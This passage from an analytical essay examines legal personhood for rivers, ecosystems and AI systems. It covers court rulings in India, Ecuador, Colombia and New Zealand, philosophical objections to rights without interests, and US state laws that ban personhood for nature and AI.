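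Many newspapers nevertheless reported that the Supreme Court had found the rivers not to be living entities. Krishna (2017) complained about this mistake two months later in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*. Gellers makes the same mistake in a note to his chapter, where he cites a BBC report and writes that the Supreme Court "overturned" the decision. The error makes his position look weaker than it is, since the High Court's reasoning has not been rejected on appeal. But the ruling is suspended, so it is weak support for the word "unequivocally".

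Jolly and Menon found that the Supreme Court had grouped the appeal against the Glaciers ruling with the one against the river ruling, which effectively stayed both rulings. Ranjan thinks the stay is very likely to remain. Eight years after the river ruling, Tatsat Chronicle reported that no government had implemented the idea or even examined it.

Other Indian judges have since made similar rulings, though fewer judges were involved than the number of rulings suggests. The High Court of Uttarakhand recognised all animals as legal persons in 2018, and the High Court of Punjab and Haryana declared Sukhna Lake in Chandigarh a living person in 2020. Justice Sharma, who had sat in the river and glacier cases, sat in both. Ranjan also lists a 2022 decision in which the Madras High Court declared all of nature a living being. The Sukhna case is the most interesting of these for Gellers's purposes,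 because engineers created the lake in the 1950s by damming a stream. It shows that a lake can be recognised as a person even if humans made it, but people value Sukhna for its water and wildlife, which a data centre does not have.

The Latin American decisions have a stronger legal basis, since Ecuador's constitution includes rights for nature and Colombia's ruling came from its Constitutional Court. Scholars disagree about how well Ecuador's judges have applied these rights. The political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin found that the courts had gradually worked out rules for the rights of particular natural entities, and rejected the claim that these rights are merely symbolic. Other researchers, whom Ranjan quotes, describe the courts' interpretations from 2012 onwards as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

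### Te Urewera and the Whanganui River

New Zealand, which is not one of Gellers's four cases, is a useful comparison because its parliament, rather than a judge, created the new legal persons. Two statutes did this, and both settled Māori grievances against the Crown (the New Zealand state). The Te Urewera Act of 2014 made a former national park, the homeland of the Tūhoe people, a legal entity with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". A board manages the land and acts on its behalf.

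The second statute, on the Whanganui River, followed long negotiations with the Crown. Krishna points out that New Zealand enacted it on the same day as the Ganges ruling. The statute created a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and has both physical and spiritual elements. Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face", represents it. Two people hold this office, one nominated by the river's Māori tribes and the other by the Crown.

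Miriama Cribb and colleagues, whom Ranjan quotes, describe the river's legal personhood as "a workaround to the complicated issue of ownership". If the river is a person, neither side has to concede that the other owns it. Personhood therefore served a practical purpose, as it does for ships, but the community that pressed the claim also had its own reasons for regarding the river as a living relation, and the Act includes the saying "I am the River and the River is me".

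Indian judges declared rivers legal persons without a prior negotiation. Jolly and Menon welcome the change of outlook but criticise the judges for creating "vaguely contoured rights" with too little thought for their legal consequences or for the country's religious politics. Ranjan adds that the judges gave no role to the communities who live along the rivers and said nothing about hydropower dams, one of the main threats. Even well-designed legal personhood can give a river few powers. According to the legal scholar Erin O'Donnell, laws that recognise living rivers often give them no explicit right to water.

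The Whanganui settlement is a clear precedent for how to make an AI system a legal person. A legislature could copy the statute, name the system in it and appoint someone to speak for the system. But the reason for the settlement mostly doesn't apply to AI. Whanganui Māori and the Crown disagreed about who owned the river, and personhood was a way around that dispute. Companies that run AI models seldom face disputes over who owns them, so they would have no similar use for personhood unless they wanted to avoid their own liability.

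### Personhood, rights and borrowed ideas

Gellers addresses these differences between legal systems in *Nature and the Law* (2025), an article in the *Review of European, Comparative & International Environmental Law*. He sorts laws on the rights of nature by form, mechanism and orientation.

Laws on the rights of nature take one of two forms. They either make nature a legal person, as with Te Urewera, or give it specific rights directly, as in Ecuador. Personhood alone doesn't settle which rights nature has. Granting rights directly specifies what nature can claim, but legal theorists dispute whether something that isn't a person can hold a right at all.

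Direct rights are much more common than personhood, according to 2022 counts from the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor that Gellers used in a draft of the article. Governments and courts had approved 260 initiatives for rights of nature, rejected 55 and overturned one. For initiatives framed as personhood, they had approved 47, rejected 12 and overturned three. Gellers puts the success rates in the draft at 79% for rights and 76% for personhood, but his own counts give 82% for rights. His conclusion that the two forms do about equally well still holds with the corrected figure.

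A more serious problem is that a ruling can count as a success without being in force. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Uttarakhand (India) High Court Case* lists the Glaciers ruling as "Approved in 2017", although it has been suspended for most of its existence. The entry is labelled both personhood and rights of nature, so the two groups probably overlap as well. Gellers treats approval only as the best available stand-in for effectiveness, and says researchers still need to find out which form protects the environment better. Some US states have moved in the opposite direction and passed laws that forbid personhood for nature or for AI.

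Mechanism is about who represents nature. In Ecuador anyone may ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights, whereas an appointed board represents Te Urewera. Gellers would also like less human-centred methods. A court could hold a trial in the forest at issue, or architects could treat birds and insects as clients and design a building around the trees already on the site. He concedes that people would still have to start and interpret all of this. In the draft, he treats AI as an instrument, for example to decode animal communication, and does not propose it as a legal subject.

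Orientation refers to purpose. Those with a technocratic outlook want measurable environmental improvement and rely on scientists, as Ecuador's Constitutional Court did in its 2021 decision on the Los Cedros forest. Those with a cultural outlook mainly want to restore Indigenous authority over land and water. In 2018 the White Earth Band of Ojibwe, in Minnesota, recognised the rights of manoomin, or wild rice, a staple that industrial farming threatened. The band later used those rights to sue the state's natural resources department over a permit to divert billions of gallons of water.

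Gellers recommends that the law be able to put nonhuman interests ahead of human ones. His example is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court stopped a major dam to save a small endangered fish, the snail darter. The example is awkward for an advocate of nonhuman legal subjects because the fish had no legal rights and an ordinary conservation statute was enough to protect it.

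Gellers also argues that the rights of nature should be tied to the places where the Indigenous peoples who inspired them live. He writes that it would be "inappropriate to export" the Māori worldview to places far from the Māori homeland, and that societies that add Indigenous ideas to their own law risk a new form of colonialism. If he is right, the Glaciers judges made this mistake when they drew on the Te Urewera Act to make Himalayan glaciers legal persons. Gellers had considered their ruling one of the two most helpful to machines. An AI system has no ancestral homeland, so on this argument the Māori reasons for respecting a river do not extend to it. Traditions that treat machines as kin could provide other reasons for respecting AI systems, but only within their own communities.

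The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu, whom Gellers cites among the critics, makes a deeper objection in a 2020 article, arguing that laws on the rights of nature distort Indigenous ideas to fit Western institutions. But O'Donnell and colleagues hold that Indigenous law played an essential part in creating these rights. Both views can be partly right about the Whanganui River. Māori brought the claim and the understanding of the river, while legal personhood came from the same body of law that created companies.

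If Tănăsescu is right that legal personhood is a Western device, a legislature that used it for AI would be taking nothing from Māori. But the legislature would need its own reason for doing so, because the reason that persuaded New Zealand's parliament was specific to the people of the river.

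## Objections to legal standing for nature and machines

Critics of the rights of nature often argue that a river cannot hold rights because it has no interests. They rely on the interest theory of rights, which explains a right by the good it protects. For example, people have a duty not to torture Joe because torture would be terrible for him, which is also why they owe the duty to him and not to the state. Williams (2025) sets out the standard form of the objection in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature* before trying to rebut it. In this form, only an entity with interests can hold rights, only an entity that can fare well or badly has interests, and only a sentient entity can fare well or badly. Rivers and forests are not sentient, so on this argument they cannot hold rights.

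The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, whom Williams cites as a proponent, applies this argument to law as well as morality. He rejects the view, held by many lawyers, that a legislature can make anything it likes a person. A parliament can validly declare a river a person, but that doesn't settle who holds the rights. A guardian who wastes an infant's money wrongs the infant, but nobody can wrong a river in that way, because nothing that happens to the river matters to it. On Kurki's analysis, the Whanganui statute works more like a trust for the people and animals that depend on the river.

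Kurki's view also weakens Gellers's use of companies and ships as precedents. A company, for Kurki, is a group of people acting together, so its personhood shows only that groups of people can be legal persons. Judges treated ships as if they were persons, which doesn't make them persons. If Kurki is right, this makes little practical difference to Gellers's argument, because Kurki accepts that a legislature may have good reasons to treat a river as a person. A court that treated a robot as a person would reach the same results whether or not philosophers called the arrangement a fiction. But Gellers also claims that justice requires the law to admit some machines, which can be true only if there is someone who can suffer an injustice.

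Williams replies that a right does not have to rest only on its holder's interests. The law gives journalists a right to protect their sources mainly because the public benefits from a free press. Companies, universities and states would have no rights if only the holder's own good could support them. A river can hold rights if the good of others counts too, because people and animals need its water. The law then creates a duty to the river itself, much as it gives a parent a right to child support partly for the child's sake.

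A critic can answer that this reply still depends on the holder having interests, and that a river has none. A journalist has a career to protect, and even in Williams's looser version of the theory, other people benefit from meeting the *holder's* interests. In 1972, Stone thought he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell whether the United States needed to appeal a case. But Williams notes that Stone later found the concepts of interest and welfare difficult to apply to nature.

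Williams also concedes that people have no duty to a river itself until an institution creates one, although they may already have a duty to protect it. This supports Gellers's claim that the law may recognise such subjects, but not his claim that it must.

### Machines with goals

Other defenders of nature base standing on having goals instead of sentience. A houseplant feels nothing, but it grows towards the light, and someone who shuts it in a cupboard seems to harm it. Williams doubts that this argument does much to support standing for rivers and forests. An ecosystem's apparent goals may be by-products of what its organisms do, and ecologists have come to doubt that ecosystems keep themselves in balance. A test based on goals could also admit "cars, radiators, and machine learning algorithms", a result Williams expects most environmentalists to reject. Williams names Gellers as an exception,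 because Gellers would consider legal personhood for robot dogs and for Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

The philosopher Paul Taylor accepted goals as a basis for respect. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that all living things have equal inherent value, an ethic that Jamieson (2024), in *The Rights of Nature*, finds extremely demanding and perhaps unlivable. Taylor tried to exclude machines because their goals, unlike a tree's, come from the people who make them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm because somebody wanted it warm.

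The distinction is clear for thermostats but less clear for modern AI. Engineers choose a neural network's training objective, but they have to test the network to find out what it has learned to pursue. Breeders have shaped dairy cows to suit people, yet people don't conclude from this that a cow has no good of its own. The origin of a machine's goals would also matter little if the machine could feel pain. Williams accepts that a machine could hold rights under existing theories if it could feel pain or rationally set its own goals.

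Requiring sentience for rights would therefore affect rivers and AI systems differently. A river would almost certainly not qualify, at least outside worldviews such as the Māori one, in which rivers have a living force. It is less clear whether AI could qualify. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But the same article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some "inner experience" within a decade.

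Kurki also distinguishes beings that others can wrong from agents that can make contracts and be held responsible for their actions. Infants belong only to the first group, and rivers belong to neither. An AI agent that could understand and keep an agreement might belong only to the second, which would make it a legal person with duties but perhaps no worthwhile rights.

If Williams is right that other parties' interests can support a right, a river has a better case for rights than a chatbot. Towns, farms and wildlife all benefit when a river is clean, but it is harder to name anyone other than the company that owns a chatbot who would benefit from giving it rights.

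### Human welfare and responsibility

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to the whole debate in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or refused rights, because they are artefacts through which people act. They regard robot rights as a first-world concern that distracts from the harm machines already do to the least privileged people through biased decisions, exploited labour and lost privacy. They also complain that the people who design, sell and deploy these machines don't take responsibility for them.

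Pope Leo XIV made a similar point when he spoke to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development". He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

In a 2024 essay for human rights scholars, Gellers answered the complaint about distraction. He acknowledged that discussing rights for machines is uncomfortable while governments violate people's rights, but he argued that scholars who put human claims first must give moral reasons. He had searched a human rights journal for articles with the keywords "animals", "nature" or "artificial intelligence" and found none. He thought the field had neglected its most basic question, who can hold rights. The philosopher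 Hannah Arendt wrote of a "right to have rights" with refugees and stateless people in mind, and most of her readers assumed that only humans could have it.

Gellers also blamed belief in human supremacy for harming people as well as other beings. He wanted scholars to speak simply of "rights" and humans to be able to lose when their interests conflict with those of nonhumans.

This answer works better for rivers than for robots. In the Atrato case, the same chemicals harmed the river and the people who used its water, so protecting one helped the other. A robot's supposed interests have no such overlap with human welfare. If a robot wins a lawsuit against a person, the benefit may well go to the company that owns the robot.

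Gellers, writing with the philosopher David Gunkel and his own earlier critic Anna Puzio, again objects to making artificial agents wait behind other claimants in *Dangerous gatekeeping* (2026). But courts and campaigners have limited time, and he has not yet identified a machine that is suffering from the delay, whereas Birhane and van Dijk can point to people whom machines are harming now.

Legal personality can make it easier or harder to hold people responsible for harms and debts. Treating ships as persons made it easier for injured parties to collect, but a company's separate personality usually protects its shareholders from its debts. If an AI system were a legal person with no assets, its maker could tell victims to sue the software. A legislature could prevent this by keeping makers and operators fully liable, or by requiring them to buy insurance. The danger therefore depends on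 how a statute allocates liability, and it is realistic because companies would have an obvious reason to lobby for protection from liability. The Regulatory Review notes that some critics already suspect companies of using uncertainty about AI consciousness to deflect oversight.

### Duties in place of rights

Some scholars share Gellers's ecological outlook but think rights are the wrong way to act on it. The Australian legal scholar Peter Burdon has edited collections on wild law, a movement to fit human law to the workings of the Earth. He argues that law should respond to the Anthropocene by developing human obligations rather than extending rights to nature. This has the advantage of placing the burden on humans, the only beings that can follow a legal rule.

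Fleurke, Leach and colleagues (2024), in *Constitutionalizing in the Anthropocene*, start from almost the same premises as Gellers. They reject the separation of humans from nonhumans and describe both as acting together in "more-than-human collectives". They derive an obligation to care from the vulnerability that everyone and everything in such a collective shares, though not equally. But they are suspicious of personhood, which they list alongside sovereignty as a legal institution that has helped people exploit one another and the nonhuman world. A reader could therefore accept Gellers's premise about vulnerability and respond to it with duties of care instead of new legal persons.

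John Rodman raised a related objection in 1977, in a review of the book version of Stone's essay. As Jamieson recounts, Rodman accused Stone of ignoring the tension between a rights model, in which separate holders have claims against one another, and an ecological model of nature, in which things depend on one another. Jamieson adds that scientists don't agree on where one ecosystem stops and the next begins. He also asks whether nature can be unjust to itself if everything is one. That question is awkward for Gellers, who begins by dissolving the line between the human world and nature. A right needs a holder and somebody else who owes the duty, so it makes less sense the more completely the two merge.

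Other critics accept Gellers's link between nature and machines but use it to argue against legal standing for both. According to New Books Network's *The Problem of Personhood* (2026), Lisa Siraganian's book of the same name groups the robot citizen Sophia and the Whanganui River as "imagined persons" and warns of the consequences of giving them rights. Verso Books' *Two problems with personhood* argues that the personhood movement has put rights above responsibilities and individual freedoms above collective obligations.

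Defenders of rights can reply that a duty achieves little unless someone can enforce it, as the ignored eviction order on the Ganges showed. If the river has rights, its guardian can go to court. But a legislature can also let people sue without creating a new legal person. The US Endangered Species Act lets private citizens sue over violations, and the snail darter's defenders used it to stop the dam.

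*Nature and the Law* lists several such alternatives, including explicit duties, stronger rights for environmental organisations and more power for Indigenous peoples. Gellers attributes the proposal on organisations to Guim and Livermore's *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong* (2021). They are sceptical that nature's rights will have the transformative effects their supporters expect. They also find it difficult to say what the interests of a species or an ecosystem are, which is a smaller problem for organisations because they can state their own aims.

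Jamieson thinks the best case for nature's rights is pragmatic. He imagines a world that needs artworks to flourish but whose laws fail to stop people from destroying them. Someone might then propose giving artworks rights in the hope of protecting them better. Since artworks are artefacts, the example suggests that a pragmatic case for rights could extend to other artefacts. But such a case requires that something valuable is at risk and that ordinary law has failed to protect it. Property law already protects robots fairly well, because their owners want to keep them.

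### Statutes against nonhuman personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first state to bar legal personhood for nature and AI in a single provision, and Utah later did the same. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but preserves the status of corporations, municipalities and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

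Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect on 1 May that year, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven categories. The list begins with AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water and land, and also includes weather and astronomical objects. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reports that the state's House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11 while activists were campaigning for the Great Salt Lake's right to exist.

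Liebman points out that these laws don't follow the leading theories of legal personhood. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies in Utah are still legal persons. Liebman concludes that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that people use it to argue over political and ethical questions. This agrees with Gellers's view that lawmakers create persons for practical reasons, but it also shows the weakness of relying on that view, since lawmakers can have practical reasons not to create them.

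The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that the legislature unconstitutionally dictated legal conclusions to the courts, which develop the common law case by case. The suit was still pending in June 2026.

The Regulatory Review lists nine states that have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, but two entries are wrong. It lists North Dakota as having a ban, although Liebman found that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". The original draft would have denied personhood even to corporations. The list also describes Tennessee's bill as pending, but it had become law in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

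Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person". The official summary doesn't mention nature. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office. These concerns are about machines taking over human roles, so they don't apply to rivers.

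Other states have continued to address the legal status of nature and AI together. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against nonhuman personhood, which he called a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's eleven categories into their bills. The Regulatory Review concludes that most of these states did not debate AI consciousness on its own terms.

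Gellers hoped that the success of the rights of nature would help machines. In these states the link has worked against machines, because legislators who wanted to stop rights for rivers and lakes included AI in the same ban.

Oklahoma's House passed its own AI bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill apparently did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes an act on AI in schools as one of the state's only AI regulations. The bill reflected the objection about responsibility, since its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

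Ohio's bill would go further and declare that no AI system is conscious or self-aware. Its sponsor based this on the belief that humans bear God's image. Such a declaration wouldn't defeat Gellers's legal argument, because companies are legal persons and they aren't conscious either. The Regulatory Review suggests that states could keep their bans but have them expire after a set period, such as ten years, or require a review if a scientific body reports a material change in the evidence.

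### Delivery robots

Legislators have been friendlier to delivery robots. In 2017, Virginia became the first state to allow them on its sidewalks. Idaho followed that year, five years before it ruled out personhood for AI. Some state laws give the robots the rights and duties of pedestrians.

Whether such a law makes a robot a legal person depends on the theory of legal personhood. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything that holds a legal right or duty is a legal person, so a robot with a right of way at a crossing would be one. A state with both laws would then both forbid and allow legal personhood for robots. Under the bundle theory, which Kurki developed, personhood is a cluster of important rights and duties, such as owning property and being able to sue, so a right of way would be far too little to make a robot a legal person.

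Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person, which leaves unclear whether a single right would count. A court could avoid that question by treating a delivery robot's right of way as a traffic rule for the company that operates it.
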